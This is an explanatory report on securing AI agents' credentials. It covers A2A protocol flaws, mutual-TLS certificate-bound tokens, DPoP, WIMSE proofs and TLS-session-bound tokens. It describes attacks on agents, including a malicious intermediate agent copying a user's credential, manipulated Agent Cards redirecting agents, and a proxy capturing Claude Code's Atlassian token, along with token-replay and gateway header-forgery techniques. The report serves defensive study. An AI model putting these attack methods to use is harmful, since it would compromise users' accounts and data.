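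Benjamin and colleagues propose combining data from the user's face with the agent's ID and permissions. An identity service that holds the user's face template can recover the ID and permissions from the result. In their best test, the system accepted the right face 96% of the time with no false matches, but this test measured face recognition and not resistance to spoofing by agents. The user must also approve new sub-agents, so Benjamin and colleagues suggest reserving the scheme for critical tasks.

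If every running copy had its own certificate and private key, the service could use a certificate check to identify which copy was calling. The check still wouldn't show that Maria had given that copy this task, so the token would have to record that. If all the copies shared one certificate, the check would identify only the group.

Chains of agents make this harder, because in A2A each agent learns only the identity of its immediate caller. Lotfi and colleagues describe a user whose task passes from agent A to agent B, which an attacker controls, and then to agent C. When C needs another credential, its request travels back through B and A to the user, who sees only that A is asking. The user supplies the credential, and B can copy it on its way to C. Certificate checks on each connection would correctly identify A, B and C to their neighbours but wouldn't show the user where the request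 began. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the whole chain, together with credentials that work only at the intended service and only for the holder of a particular key.

An attacker can enter another client's conversation while using its own valid identity. A2A gives each conversation an identifier but doesn't require the server to check who owns the conversation. Any authenticated client that learns the identifier can add a task to the conversation and receive answers based on its history. The identifier therefore works much like a bearer token, although A2A doesn't treat it as a credential. Lotfi and colleagues reported this flaw and the loss of identity along chains to A2A's maintainers, and are working with them on changes to the specification.

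### How far researchers have tested these attacks

Most of the evidence on A2A comes from reading its specification. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the text into 929 statements and a map of the protocol's possible states, then searched for attacks that a fully compliant party could carry out. Automated checks accepted 16 candidates, of which the researchers confirmed 11, discarded one as a duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. They then built formal models of three flaws: false skill claims, lost identity and unowned conversations. In each model, software found a sequence of permitted steps that led to the attack, and the proposed fix removed it. This is good evidence that the rules allow these attacks, but a particular product may have protections that the rules don't require.

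In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) attacked running software for two other agent protocols, CORAL and ACP. CORAL had a robust design, but its public implementation failed to authenticate and authorize clients properly at one of its gateways. ACP supports signed messages but does not require them, and in its less strict configurations the researchers could tamper with messages and extract data. A2A could be exposed to similar attacks because its card signatures are also optional.

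| Study | Protocols | Method | Did the researchers run attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habler and colleagues | A2A | Went through seven layers of an agent system looking for threats | No, they reasoned about them |
| Louck and colleagues | CORAL, ACP, A2A | Compared the protocols on 14 kinds of vulnerability | Yes for CORAL and ACP; they judged A2A from the literature |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | MCP, A2A, Agora, ANP | Rated 12 risks by likelihood and impact | Only a measured test of wrong-provider tools in MCP |
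| Lotfi and colleagues | A2A | Searched the specification for permitted attacks | No, but they checked three in formal models |
| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | A2A | Surveyed public Agent Cards and altered copies of them | They tested detectors, not agents that might trust the cards |

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, however, cite a laboratory experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated Agent Cards redirected agents to an attacker's address. Carleton, and Parecki and Lauber, present the localhost and mix-up attacks as worked examples. Both attacks rely on the normal behavior of browsers and OAuth clients, so there is little reason to doubt that they would work.

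## How certificate-bound tokens and mutual TLS work

A certificate-bound token works only over a connection that the client opened with a particular certificate. While opening the connection, the client proves that it holds the certificate's private key. The service then checks that the token is bound to the same certificate.

Engineers have to link the proof from TLS to the token from OAuth, and several of the weaknesses below come from how they do it.

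### The mutual TLS handshake

Every TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange messages to agree on encryption keys and identify themselves. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version. When the support assistant's client connects to a ticket server that uses mutual TLS, the full handshake runs as follows.

1. The client sends a fresh random number and its half of a key exchange.
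2. The server replies with its own random number and its half. Both sides can now calculate the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything from here on.
3. The server sends a CertificateRequest message, which asks the client for a certificate. In ordinary TLS it leaves this message out.
4. The server sends its own certificate, then a signature in a CertificateVerify message, then a Finished message, which contains a check value calculated from the whole exchange and the new keys.
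5. The client checks these and sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages.
6. The server checks the client's signature with the public key in the client's certificate. If the signature is wrong, the server must end the connection.

The client normally sends its request, with the token in it, only after all this.

The client proves possession of its private key by sending a CertificateVerify message. To produce this message, the client hashes every handshake message so far, adds a fixed label that marks the signature as a client's, and signs the result.

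The Certificate message doesn't prove the client's identity on its own, because a certificate is public. The client sends it to any server that asks, and in TLS versions before 1.3 it travels unencrypted. A thief can get a copy and send it in step 5, but can't produce the signature that must follow without the private key. Reusing an old signature fails too, because the server picks a new random number for each connection, which changes the hash that the client must sign.

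The signature also covers the server's certificate, which matters when an agent connects to the wrong place. In Mitiga's demonstration, Claude Code sent its Atlassian token through an attacker's proxy. If the token had been certificate-bound, Claude Code would have signed a handshake with the proxy, and that signature would have been useless in the proxy's own handshake with Atlassian. The attacker would have captured a token that didn't work. (The attacker in that case also ran code on the developer's machine, though, and might have copied the private key.)

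### Connections that skip the signature

A full handshake takes time, so TLS lets a client resume an earlier session. After the first handshake, the server can give the client a ticket tied to a secret they share. When the client reconnects, it sends the ticket and shows that it has the secret, and neither side sends a certificate or a signature.

A ticket can last up to seven days, and a server can keep issuing new ones. Rescorla recommends limiting how long this continues, taking into account the time since the client last signed anything. A thief who copied the ticket and its secret from the client's memory could probably connect as the client without the private key.

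Some servers have also accepted resumed sessions that they should have refused. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23419* (2025), a record in a public database of software flaws, describes a case in the web server nginx. When several sites shared an IP address and port, an attacker could use resumption to bypass a site's client certificate requirement. Hebrok, Storm and colleagues studied this kind of bypass in *STEK Sharing is Not Caring*. In one example, a server hosts a public site and an internal one, and a visitor with access to only the public site tries to reach the internal one.

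Binding should limit the damage from such a bypass. The attacker's resumed session is tied to the attacker's certificate, or to none, so a stolen token still won't match it. But the server can check this only if it has a record of the certificate the session began with. Campbell and Bishop (2023) report in *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field* that some TLS software doesn't keep this record, which can cause errors even for the genuine client. One remedy they give is to turn off resumption for connections with client certificates.

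TLS 1.3 also allows a resuming client to send data in its first message, before the server has contributed a random number. An attacker on the network can record that message and resend it without being able to read it. The server might then carry out the request twice, so an agent's refund could be issued twice. Rescorla forbids applications to use this feature unless a specification for their protocol defines which requests are safe to send this way.

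### How the token names the certificate

The IETF standard RFC 8705, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), defines the link between token and certificate. For the support assistant, the process has four steps.

1. The client connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS and requests a token, sending the short code and the secret from the user's login.
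2. The authorization server takes the client's certificate from this connection, hashes it with SHA-256 (a standard hash function) and puts the hash in the token.
3. The client connects to the ticket server over mutual TLS with the same certificate, and sends the token in the usual header.
4. The ticket server takes the certificate from its own connection, hashes it in the same way and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must refuse the request with an "invalid_token" error.

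The contents of such a token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "cnf": {
    "x5t#S256": "A4DtL2JmUMhAsvJj5tKyn64SqzmuXbMrJa0n761y5v0"
  }
}
```

The first five lines give the issuer, the audience, the user, the scope and the expiry time, which is in seconds since the start of 1970. A bearer token can contain all of these too. The "cnf" (confirmation) field binds the token to a certificate. Its one entry, "x5t#S256", holds the SHA-256 hash, or "thumbprint", of a certificate in the standard X.509 format. Campbell and colleagues calculated the hash in this example from a sample certificate.

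A thief cannot make a stolen token usable by replacing its hash with that of another certificate, because the authorization server signs the token and any change to its contents invalidates the signature. The thief also cannot construct a second certificate with the same hash, because nobody knows a practical way to do that for SHA-256.

Some tokens are opaque, random strings with no readable contents. The resource server has to ask the authorization server what one stands for, which is called introspection. The response includes the same "cnf" entry, and the resource server compares the hashes as before. A service can therefore use bound tokens without switching to a readable format.

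In both cases the protection depends on step 4. If the ticket server ignores the "cnf" entry, anyone who has a copy of the token can use it.

The ticket server also has to ask for a certificate during the handshake, before it receives the token and can check whether the token is bound. Campbell and colleagues expect many services either to require mutual TLS for everything or to put the protected part at a separate address.

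Web browsers are another reason for separate addresses. When a server asks a browser for a certificate, the browser typically interrupts the user with a window for choosing one. In an MCP login, the user's browser opens the approval page, and the agent's software requests the token. An authorization server can avoid the interruption by listing a second set of addresses, under the name "mtls_endpoint_aliases", for software that uses mutual TLS.

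A client can declare when it registers that it intends to use certificate-bound tokens. If it then requests a token over an ordinary TLS connection, perhaps because it is misconfigured, Campbell and colleagues let the authorization server either return an error or issue an unbound token. Returning an error seems much better, because an unbound token would work normally and the operators might not notice for months that they had no protection.

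### Logging in with a certificate

RFC 8705 also lets a client use mutual TLS to log in to the authorization server instead of sending a client secret. Campbell and colleagues call this client authentication and treat it as independent of token binding, though people often confuse the two. A client can log in by mutual TLS and still receive a bearer token.

If Salesforce had required Drift to log in with a certificate but kept issuing bearer tokens, the thief who stole Drift's tokens could still have used every access token until it expired. The stolen refresh tokens would have been useless without Drift's private key, because the client has to log in to redeem one. To make the access tokens useless as well, Salesforce would have had to bind them to the certificate and check the binding on each request.

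For client authentication, the certificate can come from a certificate authority or the client can sign it itself.

| | Certificate from an authority | Self-signed certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the client registers | One name that its certificates will contain | The certificate itself, or an address where the client publishes it |
| What the authorization server checks | That an authority it trusts issued the certificate, and that the name matches | That the certificate is one of those registered |
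| What happens at renewal | A new certificate with the same name works at once | The client has to register or publish the new certificate first |

In both cases the client also sends its client ID, so that the authorization server can look up which certificate or name to expect.

Campbell and colleagues warn that certificates from an authority are open to spoofing. An authorization server might trust both its own company's certificate authority and a supplier's. If the supplier's authority issues someone a certificate with the name "support-agent", that person can log in as the company's support agent. The impostor couldn't use tokens stolen from the real agent, because those are bound to the hash of the real agent's certificate, but could request new ones. Campbell and colleagues recommend trusting only a few authorities with strict enough rules for issuing certificates.

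Reading certificates correctly is also difficult. Software may have to interpret wildcards in names, enforce limits on what the key may do, and check a chain of further certificates. Names can also contain a zero byte, which some programs treat as the end of the text. An attacker who owned attacker.example might get a certificate for a name made up of "support-agent", a zero byte and ".attacker.example", which such a program would read as "support-agent". Campbell and colleagues advise developers to use an established library rather than write their own checks.

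The authorities that issue certificates for public websites are mostly ceasing to issue ones that can identify clients. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) announced that its certificates would no longer be valid for this use, because Google's Chrome browser would require separate systems for servers and clients. Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025) described a similar phased withdrawal. Chrome has since extended its deadline, and DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* gives 1 March 2027 as the last date for including client authentication in certificates.

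This is a smaller problem for certificate-bound tokens than it sounds. Let's Encrypt itself considers a private certificate authority better for many such uses. A company that runs agents can operate one or use a system such as SPIFFE, which issues certificates to running programs. It can also use self-signed certificates, which need no certificate authority.

In all of these cases, the ticket server only has to establish that the client holds the key for the certificate named in the token, so it doesn't need a certificate authority. The signature shows that the client holds the key for the certificate it presents, and the hash shows that this certificate is the one named in the token. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe a resource server that accepts any certificate during the handshake, including one the client has just made itself. Such a certificate only helps a caller who has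 a token containing its hash.

### Clients with no identity of their own

A desktop application is often what OAuth calls a public client, one that doesn't log in to the authorization server. It can still use bound tokens. Each copy of the application makes its own key and self-signed certificate and uses them with both the authorization server and the resource server. The authorization server puts the certificate's hash in the token but doesn't treat the certificate as evidence of the client's identity.

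The binding then shows that whoever uses the token holds the same key as whoever requested it, but not that either is the genuine application. The malicious program in Carleton and Parecki's localhost attack could make a certificate too, and the authorization server would give it a token properly bound to the attacker's key.

Public clients don't authenticate to the authorization server, so nothing stops a thief from redeeming a stolen refresh token. Campbell and colleagues therefore recommend that the server bind these clients' refresh tokens directly to the certificate and check the certificate each time a token is used.

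Lodderstedt and colleagues require public clients' refresh tokens to be either bound in this way or rotated. With rotation, the authorization server replaces the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the client both try to use the same token, the authorization server receives an old token and revokes the current one. It can't determine which of them was the thief, so the genuine client has to get the user's approval again. Binding seems preferable where the client can support it, because it stops the thief's first attempt, whereas rotation may only reveal the theft after the thief has obtained access tokens.

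### Replaying one stolen token

Suppose a thief has the support assistant's access token for the ticket server. The token is bound to the assistant's certificate and expires in 40 minutes. How the thief can use it depends on what else the thief has.

A thief who has stolen only the token connects from another computer, and the ticket server requests a certificate. If the thief sends none, the server can end the handshake or let it finish. If it lets the handshake finish, it has no certificate to compare with the token and should refuse the request. If the thief makes a new certificate, the handshake succeeds because the thief holds its private key, but the certificate's hash doesn't match the one in the token, so the server returns "invalid_token".

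A thief who has both the token and the assistant's certificate can send the certificate, and its hash would match the one bound to the token. But the thief can't sign the handshake without the assistant's private key, so the server ends the connection before the thief can send the token.

A thief who steals both the token and the private key can sign the handshake and impersonate the assistant from anywhere. The thief also needs an exact copy of the certificate, because the hash covers the whole certificate and a new one made from the stolen key would have a different hash. This is a small obstacle, since programs often keep the certificate next to the key, and it is public, so there are other ways to find it.

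Rescorla states that TLS gives no security for handshakes made after a peer's private key is compromised. If the assistant also uses that key to log in to the authorization server, the thief can keep access beyond the remaining 40 minutes. Any refresh token stolen with the access token also works, and if the assistant can request tokens in its own name, the thief can request them too.

Lodderstedt and colleagues add an exception for keys that nobody can copy, such as those in a security chip. An attacker on the assistant's machine may be able to make the chip sign a handshake, but only while they have access to the running machine.

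A thief who has the token and the certificate but not the private key fails when connecting directly to the ticket server. The same thief can succeed from a place on the network behind a gateway if the ticket server leaves the handshake to that gateway.

### Gateways that end the TLS connection

Large services usually put a gateway, such as a load balancer or reverse proxy, between the internet and their application servers. The gateway receives all connections and passes the requests on. The client's TLS connection usually ends there, so the ticket server behind the gateway receives only a separate connection, without the client's certificate.

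A server behind a gateway still needs the client's certificate to check the token. The 2020 standard by Campbell and colleagues left open how the gateway should pass the certificate on, and each product did it in its own way. Campbell and Bishop later described a common method in RFC 9440.

1. The client completes a mutual TLS handshake with the gateway, which checks the client's signature.
2. The gateway deletes any header called "Client-Cert" from the client's request.
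3. It adds its own Client-Cert header, containing the certificate from the handshake as a long line of text between two colons.
4. It sends the request on to the ticket server.
5. The ticket server reads the certificate from the header, hashes it and compares the hash with the token.

In this arrangement, only the gateway receives proof that the client holds the private key. The ticket server receives a copy of the client's certificate, which is public, in a header, and the comparison in step 5 gives the same result no matter who set that header. An attacker who can set it therefore needs only a stolen token and the matching certificate, not the private key.

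If the gateway skips step 2, an attacker can connect from outside and send a request with the assistant's certificate in a Client-Cert header, and the gateway will pass it along. Campbell and Bishop require the gateway to remove such headers even from connections that didn't use a client certificate. They point out that a mistake here doesn't "fail safe". Genuine requests keep working, so nothing alerts the operators. Someone has to send a forged header to find out whether the gateway removes it.

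An attacker inside the company's network can bypass the gateway and connect directly to the ticket server. The ticket server must therefore accept the header only from a gateway it can identify. If the traffic between the two is unencrypted, an eavesdropper can also collect tokens together with their matching certificates.

Red Hat's *CVE-2024-10039 keycloak-core* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Keycloak, an open-source authorization server. When Keycloak was behind a gateway that ended the TLS connection, an attacker on the local network could log in as any user or client that relied on mutual TLS. The attacker needed only the public certificate, which Red Hat considered fairly easy for an insider to get. A newer version of Keycloak could check that the header came from the gateway's IP address, but Red Hat called this check very weak because attackers can often fake an address.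 Red Hat rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 and released fixes on 21 November 2024.

Some Keycloak installations were also configured not to validate the certificates they received in headers, so the attacker didn't need a copy of the real certificate and could create one with any name.

The Keycloak flaw affected client authentication, not the check on bound tokens, but a flaw in client authentication can also let an attacker pass that check. An attacker who logs in as a client can request a new token in the client's name. If the authorization server takes the hash from the same forged header, it binds the new token to a certificate the attacker made. The attacker holds that certificate's private key, so the token would pass even a correct check at a ticket server with no gateway.

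The company can close the gap in several ways. The gateway can pass the encrypted connection through without decrypting it, so that the ticket server does the handshake itself, but then the gateway can't read or filter the requests. The ticket server can require the gateway to identify itself cryptographically, for instance with a certificate or by signing the headers it adds. Or the company can configure its network so that only the gateway can reach the ticket server. This last option is common and cheap, but it fails if the network is misconfigured. An intruder who takes over the gateway defeats every option except the first.

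Products still differ in the headers they use to forward client certificates. Envoy, a widely used gateway, forwards them only in a header of its own, according to *Support RFC 9440 (Client-Cert / Client-Cert-Chain) HTTP header fields*, a request filed with Envoy in May 2026. This is mainly an inconvenience, but it can be dangerous if a gateway removes one header while the service behind it also accepts another.

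Caches can also undo the protection. A gateway may store a response and return it to the next client that makes the same request, which would give that client the support assistant's ticket without checking the client's token. Campbell and Bishop therefore require services that control access using the header to mark their responses as not to be stored, or as reusable only for the same certificate.

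Newer proposals have the same problem. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, engineers discussed attestation, in which a machine supplies evidence about itself and the software it runs. When a client sends this evidence as part of TLS, the evidence also stops at the gateway, so one draft puts it in headers. One participant objected that the evidence has to be connected to the session.

### When a certificate is renewed

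Certificates expire, and a client can't use its old access tokens with a new certificate, even if it keeps the same private key. RFC 8705 binds each token to a hash of the whole certificate, including its dates, so any renewal changes the hash. Lodderstedt and colleagues differ from the RFC in describing the binding as a fingerprint of the client's public key.

For example, the nightly job that sorts tickets might get an hour-long token at 1:00 and a new certificate at 1:20. When it next connects to the ticket server, the token no longer matches the job's certificate, so the server refuses it. Campbell and colleagues suggest treating the token as expired, so the client requests a new one and tries again. With daily certificates and hourly tokens, changing certificates cuts short about one token per service each day.

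An open connection keeps the certificate that the client used to open it, so after the client changes certificates, the old token still works on that connection but a token bound to the new certificate doesn't. Agent software that keeps several connections open has to send each token over a connection opened with the matching certificate, or close them all when the certificate changes. Otherwise a long run may fail partway through for reasons that are hard to trace afterward.

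Refresh tokens usually still work after a client renews its certificate. A client whose certificate comes from a certificate authority authenticates with the new certificate under the same name and redeems its refresh token as before. A client with a self-signed certificate can do the same once the authorization server has the new certificate. For public clients, the outcome depends on how the authorization server binds the refresh token to the certificate, which Campbell and colleagues leave up to the server. If the server uses a hash of the certificate, each renewal could make the user log in again. Binding the token to the public key would avoid this as long as the client keeps the same key.

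Renewal does much less against a thief who has copied the old private key. The ticket server isn't notified of the change, so the thief can keep presenting the old certificate with the old token, and the hashes will match until the token expires. Campbell and colleagues write that updating the certificate invalidates the access tokens, but this is true only for a client that has stopped using the old certificate. Revoking the certificate may not help either, because a ticket server that accepts self-signed certificates need not check whether an authority has revoked one. The owner has to revoke the token itself, and even that may have no effect before the token expires if the ticket server checks tokens locally without contacting the authorization server.

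## Signed requests and tokens tied to one connection

If a gateway terminates a mutual TLS connection, the ticket server behind it has to trust what the gateway reports about the client's certificate. A client can avoid this by signing each request, because the gateway forwards the signature like any other header. Other engineers have instead tied the client's proof more closely to the connection.

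### How DPoP works

The main OAuth standard for signing requests is *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). It was designed for clients that can't easily use mutual TLS, such as applications that run inside a web browser. The support assistant would use it as follows.

1. The client generates a key pair. It needs no certificate and no certificate authority.
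2. When the client redeems the login code, it adds a header called "DPoP". The header holds a proof that contains the public key and that the client signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof, hashes the public key and puts the hash in the access token. Its response gives the token's type as "DPoP".
4. For every request to the ticket server, the client signs a new proof. It sends the token in the usual header, after the word "DPoP" instead of "Bearer", and the proof in a header of its own.
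5. The ticket server checks the proof and compares its public key with the hash in the token.

The proof is a JSON Web Token, a piece of structured text with a signature. In the format that Fett and colleagues define, its first part gives the type of document, the signature algorithm and the public key. The second part describes the request. For one of the assistant's tool calls, it might look like this:

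```
{
  "jti": "q7Vd2mXw9LkT4sRb",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://tickets.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1796430000,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The fields have these meanings:

- "jti" is a random identifier, different for every proof, so that the server can recognise a proof it has already seen.
- "htm" is the HTTP method, here POST.
- "htu" is the address, without the query string (anything after a question mark).
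- "iat" is the time at which the client made the proof.
- "ath" is a SHA-256 hash of the access token. The client leaves it out when it asks the authorization server for a token, since it doesn't have one yet.

The access token has a "cnf" entry, as a certificate-bound token does, but the entry holds a hash of the public key under the name "jkt". A public key has no expiry date, so a client that keeps its key can use each token until the token expires, which avoids the failures that certificate renewal can cause under RFC 8705.

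Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for the server, which it can make in any order. About half concern the proof alone. The request must contain exactly one proof, with every required field and the right type, and the signature must be valid for the public key inside. These checks establish very little, because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a proof that passes them. The server also compares the method and address in the proof with those of the actual request, checks the proof's age, and checks that the token's hash matches "ath". Finally, it checks that the key in the proof is the one named in the token, which stops a thief who has only the token.

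The token hash matters when a client uses one key for several users. Without it, an attacker who captured a proof made for Maria's token could attach it to another user's token, and the request could then reach that user's tickets instead of Maria's.

The address in a DPoP proof protects against servers that pass on what they receive. In Mitiga's demonstration, Claude Code sent its Atlassian token to an attacker's proxy. With DPoP, Claude Code would have signed a proof for the proxy's address, and Atlassian would have refused it. Limiting each token to one audience also stops a hostile server from using it elsewhere, but Fett and colleagues write that many deployments have found this too cumbersome.

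A ticket server behind a gateway must compare the proof with the public address the client used, not the internal address the gateway forwarded the request to. Otherwise it will refuse genuine requests.

### Copied proofs and older services

A thief who gets a token together with a recent proof, for instance from a live feed of request logs, can send both again to the same address with the same method. Fett and colleagues therefore require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, so a proof from last week's log would no longer work.

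The server can also store each proof's identifier and refuse any proof that reuses one. Strict enforcement gives very strong protection, but a large service may run on many machines behind one address, and they would all have to share the list of identifiers. Honest agent software often retries a request after a network error, and it has to sign a new proof each time or risk a refusal.

Services that don't support DPoP are a bigger gap. Such a service would probably ignore the "cnf" entry and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. That lets a company upgrade its services one at a time, but a thief can use the token at any service that hasn't been upgraded. A service that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a DPoP token presented as a bearer token. Otherwise, a thief could bypass DPoP's protection by changing one word in a header.

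An authorization server may also answer a DPoP request with a plain bearer token. The client can tell from the token's type, and Fett and colleagues require it to discard the response if it needs DPoP's protection. If a client registers as always using DPoP, the authorization server must refuse any token request from it that lacks a proof.

For public clients, which don't log in to the authorization server, DPoP also ties the refresh token to the key. The authorization server both issues and checks refresh tokens, so it can do this without help from any other service. Tying refresh tokens to a key would be a worthwhile first step for coding agents that store them in a settings file, provided they keep the private key somewhere else. Clients with their own login credential don't need this, because a thief would have to steal that credential too.

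A client can also bind the short-lived login code to its own key. It sends a hash of its public key at the start of the login, and the authorization server then refuses to redeem the code for anyone with a different key, so a thief can't use a code stolen from a log.

### Proofs made in advance

The client sets the timestamp in each proof, so anyone who controls the client can sign proofs with future timestamps. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. Malware could do this even if the private key were in a chip that never releases it. The malware could have the chip sign 60 proofs, one for each minute of the next hour, and send them to the attacker with the token.

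The token hash limits the damage because a proof for the ticket server contains the hash of one token and is useless once that token expires. An attacker who also took the refresh token could use a proof signed in advance to get a new access token, but couldn't have signed proofs for that token before it existed. Fett and colleagues therefore recommend short-lived access tokens if the servers don't use nonces.

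In DPoP, a nonce is an unpredictable string that the server picks. The ticket server refuses the client's first request with the error "use_dpop_nonce" and supplies a nonce in a header. The client signs a new proof that includes the nonce and tries again. The server can send the next nonce with a normal response to avoid another refusal. It accepts only recent nonces, and once it has given a client a nonce, it must refuse proofs that lack one. The 60 proofs in the example would fail because the malware couldn't have known the nonces for the coming hour.

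A client may reuse a nonce for many requests as long as each proof has its own identifier. A nonce can contain the server's time, so the server can measure a proof's age even if the client's clock is wrong.

A DPoP proof shows only that someone had access to the key at some point, unless the server requires a nonce. The proof then shows that they had access after the server issued the nonce. A full mutual TLS handshake always proves recent access, but nonces are optional in DPoP. A company that relies on hardware to protect its keys should probably require them. Nonces don't stop an attacker who is still on the machine and can sign a proof with the current nonce.

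### What the signature leaves out

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request's body, its query string or most of its headers. Fett and colleagues left these out because software along the way can rewrite an HTTP message without changing its meaning, and any such change would break a signature over the whole message. They rely on TLS to protect the rest, but if there is a gateway between the client and the server, that protection ends at the gateway.

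The gap is wider for MCP than for many web services. An MCP client using HTTP sends each tool call to a server as a POST request to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body, so the method and address in the proof are the same for every call to that server. An attacker who controlled the gateway could take a request to read ticket 4127, replace the body with a request to close it, and leave the token and proof unchanged. This would work only if the token's scope also allowed closing tickets.

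Kasselman and colleagues describe two further methods for agents, both from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Both methods start with a Workload Identity Token, in which an issuer ties the name of a workload (a running program) to its public key. With DPoP, the client makes its own key, and no issuer ties that key to a name.

*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) defines the first method, in which the program signs a short proof for a particular request, much as in DPoP. The sample proof in their slides, *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (2025), contains the intended address, an expiry time, an identifier and hashes of the access token, the identity token and one other token sent with the request. It has no field for the request's method or body. Kasselman and colleagues note that the format can also work outside HTTP,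 for example in Kafka, which passes messages between programs.

In the second method, the program signs the request itself. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) applies an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures, to workloads. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the program must sign the method, the path and query, the identity token and a hash of the body. If the gateway in the example then changed a request to read a ticket into a request to close it, the signature would no longer be valid. The server can also sign its responses so that the client can detect changes to them.

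Kasselman and colleagues point out that the standard's "request-target" component usually covers only the path and query. If a program doesn't also sign the server's name, someone who captures a request might be able to send it to another server with the same paths.

Both WIMSE methods work through gateways, and neither ties the request to a connection. Anyone who copies a complete signed request can send it again over their own connection, and so can a dishonest gateway that the request passes through. Kasselman and colleagues require implementers to consider this risk, and mention short lifetimes, audience limits, nonces and unique identifiers as the usual remedies.

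### Why browsers abandoned Token Binding

Token Binding was an earlier attempt to tie cookies and tokens to TLS. According to Chromium's announcement *Intent to Implement*, the browser generated a separate key for each website, signed part of the TLS handshake with it and sent the signature with its HTTP requests. A website could bind a cookie to that key. Popov and his co-authors wrote that the server could then generally detect a replay over another connection. *OAuth 2.0 Token Binding* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to access tokens, refresh tokens and login codes.

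The IETF's *Token Binding (tokbind)* page lists three standards, RFCs 8471 to 8473, all from October 2018. By then, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, had announced that it would delete its code for the feature. The developers judged that, with adoption low, the security benefit didn't justify the work of building and maintaining the feature or the risk of breaking websites. Browsers had attempted Token Binding in less than 0.01% of encrypted requests. That figure is weak evidence of low demand, though, because the feature was off by default and users had to turn it on through a hidden setting.

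The developers also doubted that Token Binding would stop the thefts that concerned them. They considered malware on the user's computer to be outside Chrome's responsibility, and had better tools against malicious scripts in web pages. Browser extensions that legitimately read cookies would need new functions to use bound ones, and a malicious extension could use those functions too. Tools that developers used to copy or inspect requests would stop working.

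Brian Campbell, who worked on the OAuth version, asked Chromium to reconsider. Another participant argued that it was very useful to know that a request came from the client and not from another, possibly compromised, service that accepts the same token. Neither Firefox nor Safari supported Token Binding, so Chromium's decision left Microsoft Edge as the only major browser that did. An update to *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023) reports that the Edge team also decided to remove it, starting with version 130.

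Several of these objections matter little for agents that run on servers, because those agents have no browser extensions. Excluding malware looks worse today than it did in 2018. Infostealers took Claude users' session cookies in 2026. If those cookies had been bound to a key that the malware couldn't copy, they would have been useless on the thief's computer.

### Binding a proof to the connection

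In 2026, Krishnan and colleagues returned to the idea for agents and other server software. Their draft on TLS-session-bound tokens adds another proof to a certificate-bound token.

1. The client and the ticket server complete a mutual TLS handshake.
2. Each side calculates an exporter value, 32 bytes derived from the secrets of this connection and a fixed label. Both get the same result, and any other connection would give a different one.
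3. When the client first uses a token on the connection, it signs a proof with its certificate's private key. The proof contains the exporter value, a hash of the token and the time.
4. The ticket server checks the signature against the certificate from the handshake, compares the exporter value with its own, and checks the token hash and the time.
5. The client sends the same proof with its later requests. The server can record that it has already checked this token on this connection, and look up that record instead of checking the signature again.

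The token contains the certificate's hash and an entry called "tls_exp", which means the server must require the proof. The proof is tied to one connection, but the session-bound token, despite its name, is not, because it doesn't contain the exporter value. If the connection drops, the client opens another, signs a new proof and keeps using the same token, so an agent doesn't need a new token after every network fault.

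One connection can carry many users' tokens, each with its own proof. Krishnan and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls another service for 100 users over a single connection. The method also works with QUIC, a newer transport that can keep a connection open while the client changes networks. The exporter value stays the same when the network changes, so the proof remains valid.

The party that checks the proof must be at the end of the TLS connection. It can be the ticket server or a sidecar, a helper program that runs next to the server and handles its connections. A distant gateway could forward the exporter value in a header, but the ticket server would then have to trust the gateway again, so Krishnan and colleagues exclude that arrangement. They also exclude web applications, because browsers don't expose exporter values to a page's code.

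At the draft's presentation to the IETF's OAuth group in May, Justin Richer asked how it would avoid failing as Token Binding had. Krishnan (2026) replied that the draft needs no new TLS extension, creates no long-lived client identifier, and covers the token exchanges that agents make. On gateways, he preferred a precise guarantee for a limited set of deployments to a weaker guarantee for more of them.

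Watson (2026) raised the more basic objection that HTTP requests constantly move between TLS connections, and the software that ends those connections often can't be changed to pass on exporter values. He recalled several earlier proposals that failed for this reason, and thought service meshes, which route traffic between a company's programs, made the problem worse. Krishnan's reply to Richer answers the security side of Watson's objection but not the practical side. The draft might suit a company that controls both ends of every connection, but a public ticket service behind a commercial gateway can't use it.

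There is some evidence that the method works. Krishnan and colleagues reported in June that one organisation runs it with sidecars, and that the implementation rejected copied proofs sent over other connections and from other machines. The organisation hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Is it stronger than a certificate-bound token?

Under RFC 8705, a thief who has both the token and the certificate can't replay the token over a direct connection, because completing the handshake requires the private key. Krishnan and colleagues write that the thief can still replay it, which is wrong for this kind of connection.

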